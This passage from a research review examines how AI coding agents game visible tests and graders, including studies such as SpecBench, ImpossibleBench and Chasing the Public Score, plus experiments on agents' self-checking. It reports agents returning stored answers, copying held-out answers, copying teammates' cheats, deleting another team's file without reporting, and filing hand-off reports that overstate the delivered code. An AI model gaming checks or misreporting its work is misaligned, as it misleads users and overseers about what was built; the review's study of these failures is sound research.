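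Longer search did not reliably close the gap. The average gap over the middle half of the runs stayed above zero throughout for every agent, and it rose in later steps for Codex and Claude Code. The worst cases often became more severe. In one run, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also wrote a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Because the outer program selected by visible score, it kept the second program and discarded the real compiler.

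Earlier work by the same group, included as an appendix, found a similar trend in code optimisation. Agents tried to speed up small components of AI models, and the researchers then measured whether training a whole model became faster. The share of tasks with a faster component exceeded the share with faster training by 26 percentage points at step 10 and by 58 points at step 100. The agents may not be to blame for part of this gap, since speeding up a component that takes little of the total training time barely affects the whole.

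### Cheating or plain failure

Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs, even though they treat any positive value of their measure, the "reward hacking gap", as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. The most common failure was what they call feature isolation. In the database task, agents wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and the grouping code could not find columns that the join had brought in. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say this was not deliberate reward hacking.

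Lack of ability could also explain the trend across models. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, did about as well as stronger models on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones. It is easier to build a feature that works alone than one that works with twenty others, so a weak model would show this pattern even if it never tried to game the tests. Whole programs were hard for strong models too at the time. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild programs from scratch, Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Zhao and colleagues ran in Claude Code, did not pass every test on any of the 200 tasks, and it passed at least 95% of the tests on only 2.5% of them.

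Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. If agents were mainly gaming narrow tests, broader tests should have helped more consistently. The researchers conclude that richer tests help an agent that has the skill but lacks feedback, and can backfire when the features are hard to combine.

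The database result is the most relevant to self-verification. The specification already required combined queries, so the agent could have written tests for them itself. The smaller gap suggests that it could fix at least some of the failures those tests revealed, but it seems to have done so only when someone else supplied the tests. This is a single task, though, and a gap can also shrink because harder visible tests lower the visible score.

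A gap between visible and held-out test results can appear even when nobody has optimised the program for the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, guided by a different suite of more than 900 programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran their own tests on the compiler, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. The suite used during development checked only that valid programs ran correctly.

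Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but a simpler description is that nobody noticed the requirement was unmet because nobody tested for it. The case also shows that the held-out suite tests more than combinations of features. Of its 299 tests for the compiler task, 61 check that invalid programs produce errors, so an agent that combined every feature correctly but overlooked this requirement would still have a gap of about 20 points.

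The dispute is partly about how to define cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that its solution was unwelcome. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts behaviour as cheating when a model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An agent whose database can't handle a combined query has broken no rule, and it is hard to argue that it exploited a loophole.

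The safest reading is that the gap measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work. The gap alone doesn't show whether the agent aimed at the tests, lacked the skill to do better, or had the skill but never tried a combined query. Only the last is clearly a failure of self-verification.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed much of this ambiguity by using tests that no honest solution could pass. The researchers took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which uses faults from real software projects, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the task description. In one version, a single test checks for a wrong value. In the other, two tests conflict, for example by requiring different outputs for the same input. The researchers discarded altered SWE-bench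 tasks that either the original solution or an empty one could pass.

The instructions told the agent to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to edit the tests. An agent that passes has therefore satisfied the test instead of following the instructions. Lack of skill can't explain a pass here, though it can explain a gap on SpecBench.

On the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70% and o3 passed 39%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. One possible reason is that tests in a large project often specify what people want more exactly than a short description does, so an agent might defer to them in good faith. It would still be relying on the grader over its own reading of the task, despite explicit instructions to do the opposite.

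Stricter instructions sharply lowered pass rates on the short problems. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero, but it also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

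These models are now several generations old, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. The method still applies, because a pass on an impossible task would mean the same thing for a newer model.

### Asking for a higher score

Users can create a similar conflict without meaning to. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied users who judge an agent's work by one number and keep asking for a higher one. They built 34 machine-learning tasks in which the agent trains a model to make predictions, such as house prices or dog breeds. The agent can see the correct answers for a public evaluation set, while a private set stays hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reports the public score and asks for another improvement.

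Chen and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on each of 34 tasks. Of the 1,326 runs, 403 (30%) contained at least one round in which the agent used the public answers as a shortcut. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462, without explaining the difference. The behaviour occurred on every task and in 12 of the 13 agents. On a task of locating characters in images of text, one Claude Opus 4.6 run got a perfect public score and a private score of zero.

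Stronger agents exploited the public score more often. After five rounds, the rank correlation between an agent's private performance and its rate of exploitation was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. SpecBench found the opposite trend, which supports the view that the two studies measure different things. An agent needs some skill and initiative to raise its score through a shortcut, but not to write a program whose parts don't fit together. *ProgramBench* found a similar pattern when its agents had internet access. A panel of model judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up source code, but on only 1% for GPT-5 mini.

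Agents seemed to take shortcuts sooner when users were more insistent. With mild encouragement, the first exploit came at round 19.67 on average, and with demands such as "This still is not enough!!!" it came at round 4.08. With abusive messages, the most extreme setting, it came at round 12.17, so the effect did not increase steadily with pressure. Each setting had only 12 runs, from four agents on three tasks.

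An explicit rule against using the public answers for training, tuning or prediction reduced exploitation from all 12 runs to one. With a softer reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test set, nine runs still exploited them. In one of those nine, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the reminder, decided not to train on the answers, and then copied them directly into its submission. The explicit rule's result is encouraging, but the user must foresee a shortcut to forbid it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses that problem by planting detectable shortcuts in terminal tasks and varying how much the prompt reveals about them.

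Other agents' work can also affect how an agent treats a visible suite. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told groups of agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any agent could see a teammate's submission, 33% cheated. Establishing that the announcement caused the cheating would require comparing this rate with the rate among agents who didn't receive it.

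The experiments isolate the effect of seeing a teammate's cheat. Among agents who saw one marked as accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". The effect carried over to a new problem where agents could not see teammates' work. There, 70% of agents previously shown an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had seen no submissions. A test suite that accepts one bad solution may therefore do more harm when other agents can read that solution.

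### Differences between current models

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. Model judges first decided whether each pass reflected a real solution. They recorded a violation only if they found in the log a specific way around the task, a knowing choice to use it, and a connection to the grade.

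On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, violations rose sharply and then fell across successive models. Claude Opus 4.7 committed violations on 24% of tasks, Claude Fable 5 on 73%, and Fable 5.1 on 11%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 2% for GPT-5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The rates fell mostly because agents stopped retrieving solutions from the project's history.

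Training that discourages shortcuts could explain the fall in violation rates, but so could differences in the models' access to project histories and the internet. The researchers did not hold this access constant, and they call the comparison descriptive. The rate also counts only passed tasks, so it may fall when a model that stops cheating fails tasks it would otherwise have passed. This can explain only a small part of the change between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

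The audit also found passes that were neither sound work nor clear cheating. In one case, an agent fetched a web page and received only the opening words of an article, but wrote that the article directly stated the agent's answer and that it had verified everything. The work passed the benchmark. The judges did not record a violation because nothing in the log showed that the false claim had led to the pass. For a user, this is still seriously inaccurate reporting, and a count of violations would not include it.

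In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a more current comparison that reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%.

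The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be explained by such error. That gap also rules out any simple rule that newer or stronger models cheat more, although the 2025 results and the public-score study both suggested one.

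Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than passing tests by a shortcut. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This agent would have passed a held-out test of free disk space. Conversely, an agent that cheats in none of these scenarios could still hand over a database that fails on its first combined query.

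## Whether an available grader displaces an agent's own checks

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two commercial coding agents the same job with and without a grader. Their results are direct evidence on whether agents stop choosing their own checks when a grader is available.

### One job, with and without the grader

The job was to rebuild a React data table in Angular; both are frameworks for building web pages. The table belongs to Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface components, and lets users sort and select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The original code, about 5,800 lines, served as the specification. The task file's instructions were to build the table as a reusable library of standalone parts, "not as monolithic demos".

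The grader consists of 222 tests that open a page in a browser, click and type on the table, and check that it behaves like the original. A library has no page of its own, so the tests need a demo, a small application that displays the components. In a correct delivery, the demo calls the library. An agent that runs the tests sees only each test's name and whether it passed. The React original passes all 222 tests and a correct rebuild would too, so the tests never conflict with the request.

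Ma and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 as the model. Each agent did the task three times under each of three prompts, for 18 runs in total. Under one prompt, the agent had no grader, and the researchers ran the tests afterwards. A second, cautious prompt let the agent run the grader at any time, but only as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third, looser prompt dropped that warning, told the agent to verify its work with the grader, and let it stop once the tests passed and it had covered the task's requirements.

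| Agent | Prompt | Scores out of 222 | Runs with tested behaviour in the demo instead of the library | Agent's own test files per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | No grader | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 10, 11, 11 |
| Claude | Grader, cautious | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Claude | Grader, looser | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| GPT | No grader | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 | 1 or more |
| GPT | Grader, cautious | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
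| GPT | Grader, looser | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

Using the grader raised the scores a lot. Every run that used it ended with a score of 221 or 222. Without it, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. One GPT run scored 161 after the agent opened the grader's help page but never ran the tests.

### Whether the score depended on the library

An agent can get a perfect score without a working library by writing the sorting code straight into the demo. Ma and colleagues therefore audited four parts of each delivery that have to track state: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They looked for library code that does the tracking and for a place where the demo calls it. A part failed if the library code was missing or if the demo used its own copy instead. In the 12 runs with a grader available, 20 of the 48 parts failed,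 eight because the library code was missing and twelve because the demo didn't use it.

The researchers confirmed this by ablation, replacing a piece of library code with code that does nothing and running the tests again. In one GPT run, disabling the library's column resizing changed nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run that had also passed all 29, the same edit left 17 passing. Disabling any of the other eleven unused parts made no difference either, while disabling any of the three sound parts chosen for comparison made tests fail. For the unused parts, the score therefore did not depend on the library. SpecBench also found visible scores that overstated the work, but more tests of behaviour could expose the fault in that case, whereas they could not here because the demo behaves correctly.

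In the worst case, GPT delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library and scored 221. Keyboard navigation, however, stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 grader runs that produced a demo. Ma and colleagues suspect that this is related to how the original code is organised. If so, agents decide where to put code partly based on convenience.

The no-grader runs are less comparable to the grader runs than the table suggests. Their agents left no demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library. These demos called the library and could not contain an agent's duplicate code, so the no-grader runs could not fail in that way. They could still fail by leaving code out of the library. One arguably did, since Claude's 177-point library had no component for arrow-key navigation, although the audit passed it. All six no-grader runs had library code for selection, sorting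 and resizing. Three of the 12 grader runs lacked it for at least one of these, but this difference could easily be chance.

Agents with access to a grader could still deliver good work. Under the cautious prompt, all three Claude runs passed every test and left the library intact, the best results in the experiment.

### The tests that agents stopped writing

The most direct evidence of displacement is the count of test files. Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests in each of the three runs without the grader and none in the six runs with it. If the grader made no difference, the three runs without it would all rank above the other six by chance only once in 84 times. GPT also wrote none in its six runs with the grader, but the drop was smaller because it wrote as few as one file in a run without it.

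However, the number of files doesn't measure how often Claude checked its work. With the grader available, Claude ran it 35 to 114 times per run and worked for 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without it. Claude seems to have remained willing to check its work, but to have relied on the grader instead of choosing its own checks.

Relying on the grader instead of its own tests worked well for the table's behaviour, since Claude's unit tests had let at least 33 faults through. An engineer with 222 browser tests might also see little point in writing more, but a careful one would still check what those tests cannot detect, such as whether another programmer could install and use the library. Claude included the file needed to publish the library in all three runs without the grader and in none of the six with it.

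Part of the change may come from Claude's choice of tools. Without the grader, Claude always set up the project with Angular's command-line tool, but with the grader it mostly used a different tool. Ma and colleagues point out that this affects the publishing file. It could also affect the test count, because Angular's tool normally creates a test file with each new component. But Claude also used Angular's tool in one of the grader runs, and delivered no test files there either.

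In the GPT run that scored 161, the agent had a grader but didn't run it. It wrote no test files of its own and finished in about nine minutes after reading over its code. Ma and colleagues stress that its library was sound, which they attribute to the agent never having started working just to pass the tests. This run also comes closest in the experiment to an agent leaving the checking to an external grader. But it is only one run, and nothing they quote from its log suggests that the agent skipped its own tests because a grader existed.

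### What the agents reported

Several hand-off reports did not match the delivered code. The agent that wrote the single file reported "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and 222 passing tests. In another GPT run, the agent reported a component library, but the library's 727 lines only displayed the table, and the code for sorting, selecting and resizing was in the demo.

A third GPT report listed "selection/sort/sizing services", which existed in the code but were not used by anything. Ma and colleagues say that all three reports name a library missing from the code, which overstates the error in this one. The report was still misleading, because a reader who sees the list next to "222 passed" will assume that the tests covered those services.

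Agents without the grader overclaimed too. Claude called its 165-point library "complete and verified" when 57 of the tested behaviours were wrong. So the grader may have changed the subject of the false claims, from how the table behaves to how the code is organised, without making them more common. Ma and colleagues quote only some of the 18 reports and do not rate them all for accuracy, so the rates of false claims with and without the grader cannot be compared.

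### What the experiment can and cannot show

Ma and colleagues say an agent has "validation self-awareness" if it chooses a check that suits the product, one that uses it as a customer would, and runs that check without being asked. They write that no agent showed this in any of the 18 runs. The term covers part of ownership of quality but leaves out repairing faults and reporting honestly.

The prompts make half of that claim hard to test. Even the no-grader prompt has a step headed "Verify your work", which tells the agent to build and test its components against the React version, so the runs don't show whether the agents would have tested unasked. The agents mostly chose their tests poorly, relying on unit tests that did not try the table out in a browser. In five of the six no-grader runs, the agent never considered a browser test. In the other, which scored 189, the best of the six,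 Claude considered one and decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

The task file, which was the same in all 18 runs, also includes the statement that "the automated checks verify a subset of this parity", so even agents without the grader had reason to expect that someone would test their work. The runs differed in whether agents could run the tests themselves. The grader was therefore more like a gauge that workers use at their own bench than like the inspection departments Juran described.

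The experiment is also limited to one task. Agents with the grader also received a set of demo pages for the React version, which could have steered them towards building a demo whether or not they ran any tests. The two grader prompts differ in the warning, the advice on how to verify and the rule for stopping, so it's unclear which of these affected Claude's behaviour. With only three runs per cell, the two failures under the looser prompt could also be due to chance.

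The no-grader scores depend on the demos the researchers wrote. The researchers lowered one score from 170 to 148 after finding that their demo supplied behaviour the library lacked. They estimate that the remaining errors affect no more than eight behaviours per run, which is too few to close the gap to 221.

Ma and colleagues leave open whether training against graders produced the habit, because they could not determine this by testing finished products. That explanation is plausible, since the grader's influence on o3 grew during reinforcement learning.

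### Models that expect an audience

The bystander effect is people's tendency to help less when others are present, partly because each person feels less responsible. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, report something similar in language models. They told a model that one or more named AI auditors, which did not actually exist, would evaluate its output and correct any errors. The model then had to find the right ID by connecting three facts scattered among log entries. The prompt began with a wrong ID, presented as a preliminary guess. They placed this puzzle inside text from one of three benchmarks but did not score the benchmark's own tasks.

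With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on puzzles set in SWE-bench text fell from 100% to 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 97% to 59% on text from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. But whenever there were two or more auditors, Shehata and Li also told the model that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong ID. Downstream reviewers see the work after it is finished and don't announce a wrong answer beforehand.

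The single-auditor condition is a much better match because its prompt claimed no agreement. In that condition, accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. Shehata and Li conclude that the claimed consensus, not the mere presence of an auditor, causes the collapse.

Other details also look more like conformity than reduced effort. In the SWE-bench condition with two auditors, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong ID 74% of the time, yet its written reasoning still cited much of the evidence for the right one. With five auditors, its accuracy rose again, to 37%. If bystanders were reducing its effort, more of them should have lowered its accuracy further, although the mix of auditors also changed.

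The exception among the nine is GPT-5.4 on text from Multi-Challenge, a benchmark of long conversations, where a single auditor cut accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of these answers. Shehata and Li think it mostly disengaged from the task, which would be the best evidence of loafing in their study, because a judge model labeled 86% of the answers "ignored". But the judge gave the same label to 95% of answers with no auditor, when nearly all were correct, so the label doesn't explain what went wrong. The same announcement barely affected GPT-5.4 with the other two kinds of text. One guess is that the model confused the puzzle with the conversation around it.

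*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is more careful with its borrowed label, which originally described people each contributing less as their group grows. It models output per member in a group of N as N^(t−1), where t = 1 means no loss. Human groups have t between 0.49 and 0.90, and debating language models have at most 0.13. In a group of four, each person would keep 49% to 87% of their individual output and each model at most 30%. The models' answers are also highly correlated, so an extra model mostly repeats what the others have contributed. This can happen without any reduction in effort, and the paper explicitly does not claim that models loaf.

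### Agents that share a job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that responsibility can get lost between agents doing real work. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to favour.

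The team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points with two other models.

A separate model read the logs and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Averaged across models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. That difference shrinks to 18 points after adjusting for whether an agent tested the program, to 17 after also adjusting for whether one noticed the harm, and to 4 after adding whether one tried to fix it.

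Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap, with attempts at repair accounting for more than testing. The analysis is correlational, and each behaviour's share depends on the order in which the behaviours enter the calculation. The model that labelled the logs had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, though it had to support them with quotations. On another task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

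Each coder had one module to write and tended to stay within it, which is a sensible way to follow instructions. The coders were not relying on an inspector. Their behavior resembles the factories' division of a craft into small tasks more than their inspection departments. Adding reviewers who had to approve each module did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

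### Evidence on expected review alone

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, came closer to isolating the sense of responsibility. Six agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, such as manufacture, inspection and freight, and each could flag a defect in the records. Some agents read that flagging was their own duty and could not be delegated, while others read that everyone shared the duty. Arslan predicted that the shared wording would reduce flagging more when the six steps were split among more companies.

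The prediction failed for both GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 345,600 requests to each. The main measure counted a defect as caught if any of the six agents flagged it, which can hide changes in individual agents. An exploratory analysis did find an effect of the wording, but it depended partly on the exact phrasing. Both models are small and missed most of the defects at any one step, and the agents read records instead of checking their own work.

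Research on review mostly measures the final result. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), adding an independent critic raised success rates by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on another. In one example, the critic tried a case that the agent had overlooked, and the agent then repaired its work and passed. Such gains are compatible with displacement, because an agent that expects a critic might check less and miss more errors, while the critic catches more than enough to make up for them.

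To detect whether a grader displaces an agent's own checks, a study would need to save the agent's candidate solution before any reviewer comments on it, then compare it with the work of an identical agent that has the same task, tools and instructions to verify but expects no review. None of these studies makes that comparison, and it seems to be missing from the literature. Shehata and Li's single-auditor setup comes closest, but their model had no tools for checking anything.

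## How well agents detect and repair their own errors

How much an agent loses when a grader replaces its own checks depends on how good those checks were. In the Angular experiment, Claude's unit tests missed at least 33 faults. To find out how typical that is, researchers need to compare the result of an agent's check with whether the work was correct at that moment. Luo and colleagues recorded both for ten models on TerminalBench 2.1.

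### Scoring the work before and after the checks

Each model attempted every task three times. Three model judges read each log and marked the action that completed the candidate solution. They also recorded whether the agent then checked the candidate, and whether its first round of checks exposed an error. As in the Coq example, the researchers then ran the benchmark's grader on the rebuilt candidate. From these labels and grades they calculated seven conditional probabilities, where P(A | B) is the share of cases with B in which A is also true.

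| Question | Conditional probability | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent check a complete candidate? | P(check \| candidate exists) | 99.53% |
| Does the check give a usable result? | P(usable result \| check) | 99.36% |
| Does the check expose a wrong candidate? | P(error exposed \| candidate wrong) | 61.43% |
| Is an error signal right? | P(candidate wrong \| error exposed) | 92.65% |
| Does a correct candidate pass? | P(no error exposed \| candidate correct) | 90.25% |
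| Is a pass right? | P(candidate correct \| no error exposed) | 51.52% |
| Does the agent repair an exposed error? | P(final answer correct \| candidate wrong, error exposed) | 49.36% |

With each model weighted equally, an average of 31.93% of candidates were correct, compared with 57.34% of final answers. The average gain was 25.4 percentage points, and individual models gained between 14.6 and 36.5 points, so what agents did after their first complete attempt made a large difference to accuracy.

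The judges marked the earliest attempt that could have been submitted, even if the agent called it preliminary, so a low score for candidates doesn't necessarily indicate careless work. A programmer who writes a rough version to see what breaks would also score badly on it.

The figures depend on where the judges placed the mark. If they put it too early, unfinished work would count as a wrong candidate, and finishing it would count as a repair. The three judges agreed exactly on its position in 74% of the runs they all annotated. The researchers also compared the judges with human-corrected labels on 20 runs, and the judges got between 77% and 87% of the labels fully right. Those labels covered whether a candidate existed, whether the agent checked it and what the check showed, but not the exact position of the mark. One of the judges, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten models under study.

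### Whether agents check at all

Agents checked at least 98% of candidates, whichever model they used. The scaffold, Terminus-2, gives the agent a single terminal and asks for an analysis, a plan and some commands at each turn. Its basic prompt doesn't tell the agent to verify finished work, so the checking seems to come from the models.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) reports that agents ran their own code much less consistently. Six models each built a small task-management program 15 times, using tools for writing files and running commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the program's demo script at least once in every trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80% of trials, GPT-5 in 53%, GPT-5-mini in 40%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none.

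Much of the difference may come from how each study defines a check. Luo and colleagues count any attempt to get outside evidence about a finished candidate, including compiling it. All six models Canedo tested used the compiler, from an average of 2.1 times per trial for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 8.6 for Haiku. Many trials without a demo run would therefore have counted as checked under the definition used on TerminalBench. The exact number is unclear because some of the compiling happened before the program was complete, and the averages don't show how many trials never used the compiler.

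Only 10% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's compiler runs succeeded. The failures were ample evidence that something was wrong, but the model never tried running the program.

The scaffold can also make agents check their work more often. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) built a scaffold called SimpleAgent that rejects a submission unless the agent has run some code and its latest run finished without an error. The agent must therefore run code at least once before a submission is accepted, even if it would not have done so without the rule. Terminus-2 has no dedicated verification step, but the agent works through a terminal, where it can easily list a file or run a program in the next command. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that another scaffold might change how often agents check and what kind of checks they use.

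The two studies also used different tasks and had no models in common, and the demo study's models are older. Readers therefore cannot tell from the figures how much of the gap comes from the scaffold or the definition.

Canedo treats the demo rate as a sign of capability and writes that it falls steadily from the strongest model to the weakest. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the table is sorted by demo rate. A model judge gave GPT-5 a higher average score for code quality than Haiku (7.08 to 6.55), although GPT-5 ran the demo less often. It also scored Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never ran the demo, slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

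### What a passing check is worth

On TerminalBench, the agent's own check passed about 90% of correct candidates, but only about half of the candidates it passed were correct. This is possible because most candidates were wrong.

Suppose that 31 of 100 candidates are correct, slightly below the 31.93% average that Luo and colleagues report. Their average rates then give the following counts, if we ignore the few checks without a usable result.

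| Candidate | Check exposes an error | Check exposes no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Wrong | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Of the 55 candidates that pass, 28 are correct, or 51%. Of the 45 that fail, 42 really are wrong, or 93%.

If 80 of the 100 candidates were correct instead, and the checks were equally accurate, about 72 correct candidates and 8 wrong ones would pass, so a pass would be right 90% of the time. But an error signal would be right only 61% of the time, with about 12 real errors and 8 false alarms. The reliability of a pass therefore depends on the quality of the agent's first attempts as well as its checks, and a developer can't assume the 51.52% applies to easier tasks.

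The published results show the same effect when comparing models.

| Model | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates exposed | Passes that were right | Exposed errors repaired | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
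| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% | 79% |

Qwen3.5-9B detected a larger share of its wrong candidates than GPT-5.5 did. But the candidates it passed were less than half as likely to be correct as those GPT-5.5 passed, because so few of Qwen3.5-9B's candidates were correct.

Surprisingly, the four models with the best final results detected a smaller share of their own errors than any of the other six. A likely reason is that their errors were harder to detect. Almost any check will catch a program that doesn't run at all. Stronger models make fewer mistakes of that kind, so a larger share of their remaining errors can be found only with a well-chosen test. If this is right, detection rates show which models are better at checking only when all the models check the same faulty work.

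The 51.52% also describes only the first round of checks on the first complete candidate, not finished work. An agent could still find the error later, and some evidently did. Multiplying each model's rates for wrong candidates, exposed errors and repairs accounts for about 18.5 of the 25.4 points gained on average. The researchers' figures don't show where the other 7 points or so came from. Later checks are the most natural explanation, although misplaced marks could have contributed.

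A first pass was still informative, raising the chance that a candidate was correct from about 32% to 52%, while an exposed error lowered it to about 7%. The last test before an agent stops seems to be less informative. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 73 tasks, each of which involved extending a software feature over several stages. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour after each stage, but the agents never learned the results. When the agent's own last test in a stage passed, the work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when that test failed and 50.4% over all stages.

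Part of the explanation may be that agents revise until their tests pass, which repairs many of the errors those tests can reveal and leaves the ones they miss. The agents in this study included the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the weakness is not confined to older models. For GPT-6 Astra, 54.5% of stages that ended on a passing test also passed the hidden tests, compared with 55.5% of all its stages.

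### Why wrong work passes

A test needs an input that triggers a fault and an oracle that detects the wrong output. The leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4 will pass any test that leaves out years such as 1900. It will also pass a test that includes 1900 but checks only that the function returns "yes" or "no".

Both problems were common in scientific programming. Hamdi and colleagues studied 249 runs in which an agent submitted an incorrect program for a finite element calculation, which can estimate, for example, how a structure bends under load. Model judges found inadequate test coverage in 73.1% of the runs. In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can pass. In 28.5%, the tests shared an error with the program. A run could have several of these faults.

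All 249 runs had failed, so the figures don't show how often successful agents made the same mistakes. The three judges gave identical sets of labels in only 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest. It received each judge's reasons and was instructed to reassess the evidence instead of taking a majority vote.

A model that writes good programs doesn't necessarily write good tests. In a separate part of the same study, models wrote programs and tests without being able to run anything. A test counted as successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones prepared for that task. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. For GPT-6 Astra, 82.4% of programs were correct and 82.6% of tests succeeded.

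Weak oracles also appear in the tests that agents deliver with their code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, from five coding agents. The study classed an oracle as strong if, for example, it compared the output with a specific value or checked that the program raised the right error. Tests counted as weak if they had no assertion or checked only that some output existed.

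The oracle was weak or absent in 80.2% of the 86,156 sets of changes to test files. This figure exaggerates the problem, because an agent may have edited a file that already contained good assertions. Among new test files, where this can't happen, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

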